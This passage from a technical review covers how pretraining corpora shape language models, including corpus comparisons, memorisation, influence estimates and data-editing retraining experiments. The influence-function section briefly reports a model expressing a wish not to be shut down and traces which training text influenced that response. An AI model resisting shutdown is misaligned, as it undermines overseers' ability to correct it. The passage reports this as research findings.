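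WebOrganizer's classifiers matched the large model on 93.5% of pages for topic and 91.8% for format. Agreement fell to 87.1% in the worst topic category and 80.5% in the worst format category. These scores cover only pages where the large model was at least 75% confident (86% of pages for topic and 79% for format). They also measure agreement with another model rather than with human readers, so accuracy on the whole corpus could be much lower.

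Source labels avoid these errors, but each one combines several properties. Adding text from PubMed Central adds medical vocabulary, the layout of a journal article and the quirks of one file converter. Removing FreeLaw still leaves any text about courts in Pile-CC. With topic and format labels, a researcher can add more science without adding more academic papers. Wettig and colleagues found that the two kinds of label are nearly independent, with a normalized mutual information of about 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that each label determines the other.

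Researchers could also apply such labels to the Pile. Wettig and colleagues trained a version of the classifiers that doesn't need web addresses, which the Pile lacks. It was slightly less accurate, at 92.1% for topics and 88.9% for formats.

The labels also show how quality filters change a corpus. When Wettig and colleagues applied the DCLM classifier to their own web text, science and technology doubled to 8.4%, product pages fell from 11.5% to 2.8%, and legal notices from 0.6% to 0.1%. DCLM-Baseline probably changed in similar ways, since its builders used the same kind of filter on similar text.

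But the topic and format labels miss much of what this filter selects for. Wettig and colleagues trained a model on randomly chosen pages with the same topic and format shares as the filtered text, and it achieved only 35% of the filter's average gain on benchmarks. The same procedure achieved 84% of the gain for FineWeb-Edu, a filter that selects educational pages. Two corpora with identical topic and format shares can therefore train noticeably different models.

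### Models trained on different corpora

Soldaini and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens from each of six corpora, including the Pile, C4 and Dolma. They measured each model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) on text from hundreds of varied sources. The Pile model did well, the Dolma model nearly matched it, and the models trained only on web pages did clearly worse. Soldaini and colleagues point out that the test gives equal weight to many small, hand-picked sources like the Pile's own, which somewhat favours the Pile.

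The corpora rank differently on multiple-choice benchmarks. Kandpal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each corpus, with the same settings and tokenizer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the corpora. FineWeb is a recent, carefully filtered web corpus.

| Benchmark | The Pile | Comma dataset | OSCAR | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
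| ARC (school science) | 37.0 | 38.0 | 35.4 | 38.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 27.8 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 29.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 35.8 | 39.9 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 28.6 | 32.4 | 30.4 | 34.2 |
| CommonSenseQA (general common sense) | 31.5 | 29.6 | 32.1 | 33.6 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66.8 | 65.8 | 69.7 | 73.4 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 38.2 | 39.4 | 39.7 | 40.3 |

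On average, the model trained on the Comma dataset scores a little over one point higher than the model trained on the Pile, and the FineWeb model scores about four points higher. Many of the differences are small, and Kandpal and colleagues report single scores with no measure of the variation between runs. All four models also score close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. The 12-point gap between FineWeb and the Pile on HellaSwag is much harder to attribute to chance. HellaSwag depends heavily on topics such as hobbies and sports, which are common on the web.

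The Comma dataset includes some text written as questions and answers for training models on specific tasks, which might give it an unfair advantage. Kandpal and colleagues trained another model without that text. It scored 37.6 on HellaSwag, down from 39.9 but still above the model trained on the Pile, and the other scores changed less.

The Comma model, with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of training data, averaged 54.7% over 11 benchmarks, compared with 53.4% for Meta's first LLaMA model of the same size. It did better on MMLU (42.4% vs. 34.8%) and on a programming test, HumanEval (36.5% vs. 19.9%), but much worse on HellaSwag (62.6% vs. 76.2%). LLaMA also had a different tokenizer and training setup, so the data may not account for all of these differences.

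Comparing Pythia with newer models gives even weaker evidence about data. In the *Dolma* paper, a Pythia model with about 1 billion parameters averages 54.5% on eight benchmarks and an OLMo model of similar size averages 60.3%, but the OLMo model had trained on nearly ten times as many tokens.

The way a corpus was built can also raise scores on particular benchmarks. *OLMoE* (2024) compares Dolma 1.7, a later version of Dolma, with the DCLM-based mix that OLMo 2 also uses. Training on the DCLM-based mix gives higher scores on all three benchmarks, especially MMLU. The paper attributes this to DCLM-Baseline having been developed through a series of experiments aimed at improving scores on MMLU and other benchmarks.

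*DataDecide* (2025) offers a broader set of controlled comparisons. It released models in 14 sizes, trained with three random seeds on each of 25 versions of the training data, including C4, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, and it released the text as well. Three of the versions mix Dolma 1.7 with 25%, 50% and 75% DCLM-Baseline. These correspond to h = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in the mixture formula, with Dolma 1.7 as the reference distribution, so researchers can measure how a model changes between two corpora without training any models themselves.

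## Evidence from counting and attribution, without changing the data

Retraining a model on altered text takes a lot of compute, so researchers often start by studying the corpus unchanged. They count how often something occurs in it and compare the counts with what a model can do, or they use saved checkpoints to estimate how much particular passages contributed. Without a control run, they need another basis for comparison, and the things they compare often differ in more than one way.

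### Term counts and accuracy

Biderman and colleagues tested whether Pythia models do better on questions about things that occur often in their training text, and when in training this begins. They asked the models to add and multiply pairs of numbers, the first from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50. For each first number, they averaged accuracy over all the second numbers and compared it with how often the first number had occurred in the training text up to the checkpoint being tested. They also used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and for each question counted the training sequences that contained all the important names in the question and its answer.

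Frequency and accuracy were uncorrelated up to step 65,000, or 45% of the way through training. After that, accuracy began to correlate with frequency in the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common tenth of numbers and the least common tenth widened during training.

Models with fewer than a billion parameters could hardly do the tasks, even with 16 solved examples in the prompt. A model that gets almost everything wrong can't do much worse on rare terms, so the apparent threshold may partly be the point at which models became accurate enough for a difference to show.

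All the models were trained on the same text in the same order, so the data can't explain the differences between model sizes. The differences between terms are harder to interpret. The numbers 10 and 20 are common in text, but they are also easy to multiply by. A famous person appears in more documents than an obscure one, and in more kinds of document, often alongside the same few facts. A count of names doesn't separate these differences.

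### How often two terms must occur together

Frequency also seems to be related to how a model represents a fact internally. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied about two dozen factual relations, such as the one between a musician and their instrument.

When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", it forms a vector of activations s for "Miles Davis" in one of its middle layers. Many computations later, it forms another vector o, from which it predicts "trumpet". For some relations, a simple linear formula approximates everything in between:

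o ≈ Ws + b

The same matrix W and vector b work for nearly every musician. Merullo and colleagues estimated them from eight examples per relation by averaging how o responds to small changes in s, then used the formula to edit s so that the model would name a different instrument. They call the share of successful edits "causality" and regard a relation as almost perfectly linear if its causality is above 0.9. The term refers to the effect of editing activations, while the link to the training data is still a correlation.

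They measured that link by counting how often both terms of a fact occurred in the same training sequence, using eight checkpoints of each of two OLMo models. They also tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. They had no record of its training batches, so they took counts for the whole corpus from the search tool that Elazar and colleagues built for their audit.

For OLMo-7B, average causality passed 0.9 when the pairs in a relation occurred together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, but Merullo and colleagues point out that three models are too few to tell.

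In the OLMo models, causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object occurred together (0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) occurred. This makes the frequency of the individual terms a less likely explanation for the pattern. The total amount of training doesn't explain it either, because relations with enough co-occurrences were already linear in early checkpoints.

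A model can know facts that appear less often than the threshold. OLMo-7B gave the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. Causality for that relation was 44%, so the model must get many of these answers in a way that the linear formula doesn't capture.

The study includes more than 10,000 terms, but each relation gets a single causality score, so the correlation rests on about two dozen relations per checkpoint. Those relations differ in subject matter as well as frequency, since countries and their largest cities appear in text on almost every subject, while stars and constellations belong to a narrow one. Researchers would have to change the counts and retrain to find out whether frequency itself makes a relation linear.

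Merullo and colleagues also used the linearity of a term's relations to predict how often the term occurs in the training data. They trained a statistical model to do this on OLMo-7B, then applied it to GPT-J. For the objects of relations, 65% of its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count in the Pile, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times by their count, but the model predicted 5,826 when the fact concerned Prince William and 131 when it concerned Prince Harry.

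### Text that a model can reproduce

Memorisation links a model more directly to particular documents. The usual test prompts the model with the first k tokens of a training sequence and checks whether the model, choosing the most likely token at each step, reproduces the next ℓ tokens exactly. Biderman and colleagues set both k and ℓ to 32 and tested the first 64 tokens of every sequence in Pythia's training data.

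Biderman and colleagues found that memorised sequences were spread evenly across training. They counted them in batches of 512 sequences, and the counts closely fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes random events that happen at a constant rate. They had expected the models to memorise more of the text from late in training, because the models had less time to absorb it into a general representation.

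A good fit to a Poisson distribution does not rule out a small trend. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. If batches contained ten memorised sequences on average and the rate drifted by up to 10% either way during training, the variance would rise from 10 to at most 11, which is hard to see on a plot.

A model could pass the test without having seen that particular sequence, for example by continuing a numbered list or reproducing a standard licence it saw elsewhere. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) therefore divides extractable text into three groups: passages with many copies in the training data (recited), predictable templates (reconstructed) and the rest, which the model saw only rarely (recollected). Statistical models that used these groups predicted memorisation better than a baseline without them.

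Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, looked for another property that might distinguish memorised text. They took about 10,000 sequences from an existing list of extractable text and applied a looser test, counting a sequence as memorised if the output included more than half of the two-token runs in the true continuation. They report that 79% of memorised sequences had low redundancy, meaning that the tokens in the prompt were hard to predict from one another. When they replaced 30 of the 32 prompt tokens, the scores of memorised sequences fell by 0.6 and those of the others by 0.01.

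This is weak evidence that redundancy matters. The non-memorised sequences already scored close to zero, so their scores could hardly fall. The printed formula for redundancy can't produce a value above 2, but Zhang and colleagues report averages between 4.15 and 4.45. These look more like entropies, which measure variety, in which case higher values would mean less redundancy. They also conclude in their abstract that more redundant text is easier to memorise, which contradicts the 79% figure.

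*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) studied when memorisation develops. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues sampled 32 recited sequences, which have more than five copies in the training data, and 32 recollected sequences, which have five or fewer. For each group, they added 32 sequences in the same frequency range that the final model could not reproduce. They excluded code and repetitive text.

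In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, loss on recited sequences separated from loss on the comparison sequences by step 256, and loss on recollected sequences did so by step 1,000. Eichin and colleagues take this as a sign that much memorisation happens very early, but the early gap for recollected sequences must mostly reflect text that was easier to predict in the first place. Step 1,000 is only 0.7% of the way through training. If a sequence has five copies scattered at random, the chance that the model has trained on even one of them by then is about 3%.

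Eichin and colleagues then split changes in each sequence's loss into contributions from the sequence itself, from other training text and from weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Updates from a memorised sequence lowered the loss on that sequence more directly than updates from a comparison sequence lowered its own loss. Updates from other text tended to undo what the model had learned about recited sequences but had little effect on recollected ones. This would explain why some passages need many copies to stay in the model while others need only a few.

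These contributions come from simulated updates. At every checkpoint, Eichin and colleagues placed each sequence in a batch and calculated what a training step would have done. They left out one of Adam's two running averages and estimated the other because they thought no optimizer states were available for Pythia. EleutherAI's repository for the 1-billion-parameter model includes these states, so other researchers could check how much the omission matters.

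The 32-token test is fragile because a single different token makes a sequence fail. When Eichin and colleagues repeated the test on sequences from an earlier list of memorised text, between 10% and 20% failed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

### Comparison with text held out of training

A better estimate of memorisation would compare a model's performance on a passage with its performance had it never trained on that passage. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, estimate this with difference-in-differences, a method economists use to study the effects of policies. They compare how much a model improves on text it has trained on with how much it improves, over the same period, on validation text it never trains on.

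Let Y be the average log-probability that the model gives to a group of sequences. If it trains on group g between checkpoints a and b, the estimated effect at b or any later checkpoint c is

effect = [Y_c(g) − Y_a(g)] − [Y_c(validation) − Y_a(validation)]

Suppose the average for the trained group rises from −5,100 to −5,000, while the average for the validation text rises from −5,050 to −4,970. The model has improved by 100 on the trained group and by 80 on the validation text. Of the 100, 80 is general progress in predicting text, and the remaining 20 is the estimated effect of training on those sequences.

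This calculation assumes parallel trends, which means that if the model had not trained on the group's sequences, it would still have improved on them by the same amount, on average, as on the validation text. The two sets don't need to be equally difficult, because the calculation measures improvement on each set from that set's own starting point. It also assumes that a sequence doesn't affect the model before the model trains on it.

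Lesci and colleagues sampled 100 sequences from each 1,000-step stretch of training, 14,300 in all, plus 2,000 validation sequences. They used the models trained on the deduplicated Pile to reduce problems from hidden copies, and focused on the first pass through the data, which ends at about step 95,000. The method estimates an average effect for each group of sequences and can't identify which individual sequences a model memorised.

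Larger models memorised more and retained it longer. The immediate effect of training on a group was larger early in training and rose and fell with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Much of the effect then faded, levelling off after about 25,000 steps, and the smallest model retained nothing measurable. At the end of the first pass, the models had memorised the text they saw last most strongly. Lesci and colleagues suggest that updates are smaller by then and overwrite less of what came before.

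This conflicts with the even spread that Biderman and colleagues found. Lesci and colleagues think the difference comes from the metrics and statistical methods. An average log-probability can reflect a slight improvement on thousands of ordinary sequences, while the 32-token test counts only the few sequences that a model can reproduce exactly. Many of those appear several times across training, so the position of any one copy should matter less.

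Both papers nevertheless recommend putting sensitive text early in training. Lesci and colleagues expect the model to forget more of it that way, while Biderman and colleagues want developers to have time to notice if the model memorizes it.

Because the Pile's documents were shuffled, the trained and validation sequences should differ mostly by chance, which makes comparing them much cleaner than comparing common and rare terms. However, EleutherAI removed near-copies from the training text but not from the validation text, so a validation sequence may still have a near-copy in the training data. Training on that copy would improve the model's performance on the validation sequence and so cause the method to underestimate memorisation.

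### Influence estimates

Difference-in-differences measures how training on a passage changes the model's prediction of that same passage. Influence functions aim to estimate how training on a passage changes anything the model does. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes the underlying question as how the model's weights and outputs would change if the training data contained one more copy of a given example.

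An influence function answers without retraining. At the end of an ideal training run, the pushes on the weights from all the examples balance out. Taking one example away upsets the balance, and the weights settle somewhere slightly different. For a model with weights w trained on N examples, the new weights after removing example x are approximately

w₋ₓ ≈ w + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(w, x)

Here ∇L(w, x) is the gradient of the loss on the removed example. The Hessian H describes how the training loss curves around w. Multiplying by its inverse moves the weights further in directions where the loss curves gently and less where it curves sharply. Researchers can then estimate how the new weights would change the probability of a particular answer.

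For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Anthropic extended the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. For a response in which a model expressed a wish not to be shut down, the most influential training text for an 810-million-parameter model shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential text shared themes with the response, such as survival and AIs with humanlike emotions. A small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence, but no single sequence had enough influence to suggest that the model was copying it.

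The formula relies on assumptions that language models don't meet. Lesci and colleagues list three: the loss has a single lowest point with no flat directions, the Hessian is positive definite (the loss curves upwards in every direction), and training has fully converged. The formula can give large errors when these assumptions fail. Baker and colleagues also estimate the effect of a small change in the data, but use covariances instead of inverting a Hessian.

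A study from August 2026 asks a different question and avoids the Hessian altogether. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measure how far each update moves a model toward the weights it will have at the end of training. If w* stands for the final weights and Δ for an update, the contribution of that update is

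|w* − w|² − |w* − (w + Δ)|² = 2Δ·(w* − w) − |Δ|²

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 2 and ends at 5. An update of +1 at the start reduces the squared distance to the final value from 9 to 4, so it contributes 5. An update of −1 would instead increase the squared distance to 16, so it would contribute −7. Nishida and colleagues score individual sequences by treating each update as a sum of the sequences' separate gradients and using the nearest saved checkpoint in place of the exact weights at each step.

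They applied this to 18 Pythia training runs that varied in model size, starting weights and data order. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000. Before step 70,000, almost no sequences pushed the model away from its final weights, but 8% to 10% did near the end.

They also used a classifier to sort training sequences into 26 topics. In the first half of training, science and computing made up a large part of the lowest-contributing 5% of sequences. Later, their share of that group fell while the share of books and literature rose, and science and computing became more common among the highest contributors. The pattern was broadly the same in every run except one already known to have gone wrong.

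The method is approximate. When Nishida and colleagues retrained short stretches of the 70-million-parameter model and saved every step, its estimated scores correlated with the exact ones at 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. It is therefore least reliable for the early period, when literature appeared to matter more. The scores for individual sequences also assume plain gradient descent, whereas Pythia was trained with Adam.

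The rankings also depend on which weights are used as the target. Using the weights at step 140,000 instead of the final ones hardly changed the rankings, but using much earlier weights changed them a lot. Nishida and colleagues also tried a more conventional measure, which compares the gradient of a training sequence with the gradient of the loss on held-out text about a chosen topic. Those results depended on the topic, and the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently.

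Topics also differ in vocabulary, formatting and difficulty. Sequences with high perplexity contributed more than their share in the middle of training, so part of the shift between topics could be a shift in difficulty.

Every run that Nishida and colleagues studied used the same mix of text throughout, though they see their results as support for the common practice of adding more mathematics and code late in training. A high score means that a sequence moved the model toward the weights this mix produced. A different mix would have led to different weights, which might have been better or worse.

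## Editing the text and retraining from a checkpoint

Counts, memorisation tests and influence estimates all use a model as its developers trained it. To find out how different training text would have changed the model, researchers can go back to a saved checkpoint, edit the text that came next and repeat that part of the training.

### The procedure

1. Load a checkpoint from step s together with its optimizer state.
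2. Reconstruct the text that the original run used between step s and a later step t, and edit the chosen documents.
3. Train from s to t on the edited text, in the original order and with the original learning rate at each step.
4. Give the resulting model and the control run the same test.

If F is the score on the test, w_t the control run's weights at step t, and w′_t the weights after training on the edited text, then

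effect = F(w′_t) − F(w_t)

The two runs are the same up to step s, so the difference between them reflects only the text between s and t. If an edit has no effect, this kind of text may not matter, or the model may already have learned what it needed from examples before step s.

Training programs join documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of fixed length, so replacing a document with a longer or shorter one moves every later boundary and changes text that the researcher meant to leave alone. Nadkarni and colleagues therefore looked for replacements with exactly the same number of tokens, and found them for more than 96% of the documents. When a replacement was a few tokens too long, they shifted the rest of that sequence to the right and cut off the end.

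Researchers can use the published model as the control run, as Biderman and colleagues did with Pythia, or retrain on the unedited stretch themselves. A fresh control run takes more compute, but it uses the same machines and software as the edited run, and researchers can repeat it to measure the noise.

### Changing pronouns near the end of Pythia's training

Biderman and colleagues tested whether the frequency of masculine and feminine pronouns in the training data affects how strongly a model associates jobs with genders. They took four models trained on the deduplicated Pile, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and restarted each from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training (the last 7%, or about 10,000 steps). They replaced the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones, then trained each model to the end. For the 1.4-billion-parameter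 model, they also ran a longer version over the last 63 billion tokens (21%).

Two conditions made a large effect less likely. Both stretches fall within the second pass through the deduplicated Pile, so the models had already trained on the same documents with the original masculine pronouns. The learning rate was also approaching its minimum by then, which is a tenth of its peak.

An adapted version of WinoBias, a test of how a model links pronouns to occupations, measured the effect. One item begins "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were." This is followed by a question about whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the proportion of items on which the model gives a higher probability to the stereotyped pronoun, in this case "her". A score of 1 means the model always follows the stereotype, and 0.5 means no bias.

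The edit lowered the score at every model size. It switched the 6.9-billion-parameter model from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the edit affects larger models more because they can learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns.

However, a model that always answered "her" would also score 0.5 if half the stereotyped answers were feminine. Removing nearly every "he" and "him" from the text could push a model toward answering "her" whatever the occupation. A fall toward 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that the model associates jobs with genders less than before. The reversal is harder to explain this way, because always answering "her" would not bring the score below 0.5 on a balanced set of items.

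The second test, CrowS-Pairs, consists of pairs of sentences in which one sentence expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence. Biderman and colleagues used only the pairs about gender, from a revised English version that addresses earlier criticism of the test. Bias fell in all four models, most clearly in the larger ones, which started with more bias.

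The CrowS-Pairs score also fluctuated during training. Biderman and colleagues leave open whether the model's bias was changing as much as the score did or CrowS-Pairs is an unreliable measure. Their explanations for the two tests are also hard to reconcile. For WinoBias, they suggest that larger models show less stereotypical bias because they learn more complex relationships, while for CrowS-Pairs they suggest that larger models learn biased patterns more strongly.

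The pronoun edit did little damage to the models' general ability. There was no major drop in accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word that depends on a long passage of context. This is roughly what one would expect, since the edit changed a small part of each document and left its subject matter alone.

### From one experiment to a recipe

Nadkarni and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a general procedure. A researcher selects test items on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, finds the training documents that might be responsible, then modifies those documents and retrains. Each choice should follow from a hypothesis about the data. For example, to test whether a model learns a country's capital from documents that mention both, the researcher should find those documents and edit them so that the city and country no longer appear together.

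They first tested this hypothesis on ParaRel, a collection of facts that each link a subject to an object, such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". They used 12 kinds of relation on which both OLMo 2 models (1 billion and 7 billion parameters) did better than chance. A model's answer was correct if it gave the right candidate the highest probability in a list of possible answers.

To select the items, Nadkarni and colleagues counted a fact as learned at a checkpoint if the model first answered correctly there and kept doing so at the following checkpoints, up to step 10,000 for the smaller model and step 30,000 for the larger one. This reduces the number of lucky guesses counted as learning. The smaller model had learned at least 80% of the facts by step 4,000 and the larger one by step 3,000, so all the experiments use early stretches of training. The published checkpoints of the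 1-billion-parameter model were too far apart for this, so they retrained it from scratch for 10,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 500.

### Removing facts from the text

To try to keep the model from learning a fact, Nadkarni and colleagues searched the stretch of training text just before the point where the model had learned it. They replaced every document that mentioned both the subject and the object with an unrelated document from the following stretch. In a more drastic version, they replaced every document that mentioned either one. The table gives the size of each edit.

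| Model and steps | Documents with both terms | Their share of tokens | Documents with either term | Their share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1,500–2,000 | 2.9% | 6.1% | 24.0% | 37.3% |
| 1B, 2,500–3,000 | 4.7% | 8.5% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| 7B, 2,000–2,150 | 2.2% | 4.7% | 43.7% | 53.4% |
| 7B, 3,000–3,150 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 17.3% | 28.2% |

Each experiment targeted between 62 and 367 facts, and the results are averages over five training runs. Replacing the documents that contained both terms lowered accuracy on the target facts in every case, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline, the score from always giving the most common object for the relation. Replacing the documents that contained either term suppressed learning completely.

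When Nadkarni and colleagues removed the co-occurrences, accuracy fell, so the co-occurrences are a cause of learning. Studies that only correlate frequency with accuracy could not establish this. Accuracy stayed above the baseline, so the co-occurrences in that stretch are not the only cause.

Nadkarni and colleagues offer several explanations for the accuracy that remained. The model may have learned part of the fact from unedited text before the checkpoint. It may combine several documents, one linking the subject to some third thing and another linking that thing to the object. Documents about different terms that the model represents in a similar way may also help. Exact text matching can also miss documents that express the fact in other words, such as one that calls Athens "the Greek capital" without containing the word "Greece".

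The complete suppression is harder to interpret because the edit was so large. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that documents mentioning the entities caused the learning, even though those with both entities account for only part of it. But the edit also removed the words themselves from most of the model's recent training data. A model that has rarely seen "Athens" may give it a low probability whatever the question. The experiment can't separate this effect from the loss of indirect evidence about Greece.

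In a further experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents containing both terms with documents that express the same kind of relation between other entities, rather than with unrelated documents. For example, they might replace a text about one capital city with a text about another. Accuracy fell by about as much as before, so the model evidently needs text about the particular pair rather than more text about capitals in general.

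### What the control items establish

Accuracy on the target facts could also have fallen because the edit made the model slightly worse at everything. To check this, Nadkarni and colleagues measured accuracy on all the other facts in the test as a control. It hardly changed, even when the edit replaced half of the tokens. The effect was therefore specific to the target facts, which supports a direct link between them and the edited documents.

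The model was learning the targets during that stretch, but it had already learned many of the control items or would not learn them until later, if at all. A disturbance that slowed the learning of any new fact would therefore appear mainly in the targets. Replacing the same amount of text without changing the documents about the target facts would test for this.

Control items that closely resemble the targets can reveal a different problem, which is that similar documents can become more probable even when they were not inserted. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training, replacing some of the original text with new documents, and used the published run as the control. They paired similar documents and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair to insert. The average log-probability per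 token still rose by 0.042 in arXiv papers that they never inserted, while inserting a paper raised it only 0.023 above its partner. Without the partners, they would have attributed the inserted papers' whole increase to training on those particular papers.

### Bringing facts forward

Nadkarni and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment. They chose facts that the model learned in the next stretch of training, took the documents from that stretch in which the subject and object occurred together, and moved them into the current stretch, where they replaced between 1.3% and 9.9% of the documents. Accuracy on the target facts rose well above the baseline in every case, and accuracy on the control items again changed very little.

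Accuracy did not reach 100%, although the original model got all of these facts right by the end of the next stretch, so other documents in that stretch, or more training, must also have contributed. The increase in accuracy after documents were added agrees with the removal experiments. It also makes general damage a less likely explanation for them, because damage might lower accuracy when documents are removed but can't raise it when they are added.

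### Pronouns in OLMo 2

The second case study uses WinoBias again, but this time the model has to say which profession a pronoun refers to. In a typical sentence, "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," the answer should be the developer whether the pronoun is "she" or "he". A model is biased if it answers correctly only when the pronoun fits the stereotype for the profession. A general preference for feminine pronouns could improve the score in the Pythia experiment, but it can't here because the answer is a profession.

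Nadkarni and colleagues selected pairs of sentences on which the model showed this bias, then searched the training text for documents that mentioned the professions in those sentences. For professions with a male stereotype, they changed masculine pronouns to feminine. In a separate run, they changed feminine pronouns to masculine for professions with a female stereotype. They used a grammar parser to decide whether "his" should become "her" or "hers". The edits affected between 4.5% and 12.1% of documents but less than 1% of tokens.

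Bias fell in both models and in both directions. The smaller model was more biased and changed more, whereas in the Pythia experiment the larger models had changed most. The two experiments differ in the test, the models and the stage of training, so the disagreement is weak evidence about the effect of model size. The samples are also small. The run that changed feminine pronouns to masculine in the 7-billion-parameter model used only 18 sentence pairs, so one pair shifts the result by more than five percentage points.

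The swap changed pronouns whether or not they referred to the person in the profession. In a document about a nurse who treats her brother, it would change every feminine pronoun, including any that refer to other people. The result therefore supports a link between bias and pronouns anywhere in the same document as the profession, which is less specific than a link between bias and statements about women or men in that job.

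### Questions without two clear terms

Many exam questions, such as "What functions without contact between objects?", don't link one named thing to another, so there is no pair of names to search for. For these questions, Nadkarni and colleagues used two search methods to find relevant documents, with the question and its correct answer as the query. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) uses a trained model to turn each text into a vector and compares the vectors.

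For each question, they replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents in the stretch with low-scoring ones from the next stretch. The tests were MMLU, OpenBookQA and SciQ, another set of science questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions the model had just learned, averaged over three runs. The baseline is a simple guessing strategy.

| Test and model | Control run | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced | Baseline |
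|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, 1B | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| SciQ, 7B | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |
| MMLU, 1B | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| MMLU, 7B | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |

The 1-billion-parameter model lost 41.5 points on SciQ, or about 64% of its advantage over the baseline, and 13.8 points on MMLU, or 22%. Accuracy stayed well above the baseline in every case. In preliminary experiments, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made very little difference, so the remaining accuracy probably doesn't come from documents just below the cut-off.

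Removing the BM25 documents always had the larger effect. BM25 may be better at finding the documents that matter, but it also removed more text. For MMLU and the smaller model, the two methods replaced similar numbers of documents (10.2% and 11.1% of the total). The BM25 documents were longer, though, and made up 17.9% of the tokens, compared with 10.9% for DPR.

Nadkarni and colleagues used GPT-5 to rate the relevance of a sample of the matched documents. Depending on the test and the search method, 9.8% to 61.3% of the sampled documents contained enough information to answer the question, and 39.8% to 91.8% were on a related topic. BM25 did better than DPR on every test. One of the researchers rated a smaller sample by hand and agreed with GPT-5 moderately well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Many of the replaced documents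 therefore could not have taught the model the answer directly, which may be another reason suppression was incomplete.

Moving relevant documents into an earlier stretch gave more uneven results. With BM25, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions it had not yet learned rose from 11.9% to 59.4% on SciQ and from 13.6% to 53.7% on MMLU. The smaller model reached 29.1% on MMLU, barely above the baseline. With DPR, its score on OpenBookQA fell from 15.2% to 13.6%, a change well within the spread between runs.

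These case studies cover short, early stretches of training, which limits what they imply about the finished model, as Nadkarni and colleagues acknowledge. If an edit keeps a model from learning a fact by step 2,000, that fact could still appear thousands of times in later training text.

### Giving a word a new role

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to a later stage of training and changed single words. They had noticed that Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model solved more mathematics problems when its response began with a blank line and the word "Okay". In the text for this stage, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, which are machine-written examples of working through a problem. This pairing might have made the word a cue for reasoning, and an edit could test that.

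Wang and colleagues trained three models from the last checkpoint of the main training stage, each on a different version of the same 10 billion tokens, with the same order and random seed. The first version was the original text. In the second, they changed every "okay" to "chicken". In the third, they made the same change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in short question-and-answer documents. They then tested each model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and supplied the first word of each response. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

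| First word supplied | Original text | "Okay" changed to "chicken" | Same, with "Okay" as a question label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Okay | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| Chicken | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |

With the original text, a response that began with "Chicken" usually went wrong. Given one factorisation problem, the model made up a different problem about chicken nuggets. After the change, "Chicken" worked almost as well as "Okay", and the model still used the word to mean a bird or food in other contexts. The word's effect depended on the kind of text that had followed it in training, not on its meaning.

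"Okay" kept its effect even though the second version of the text didn't contain it. The model had become very unlikely to produce the word at that point on its own, but it still reasoned when Wang and colleagues supplied the word. "Okay" already improved accuracy before this stage of training, so the model had probably learned the association from earlier text. The effect disappeared only when the new text used "Okay" in a different role, after which the model responded to the word by writing an unrelated question.

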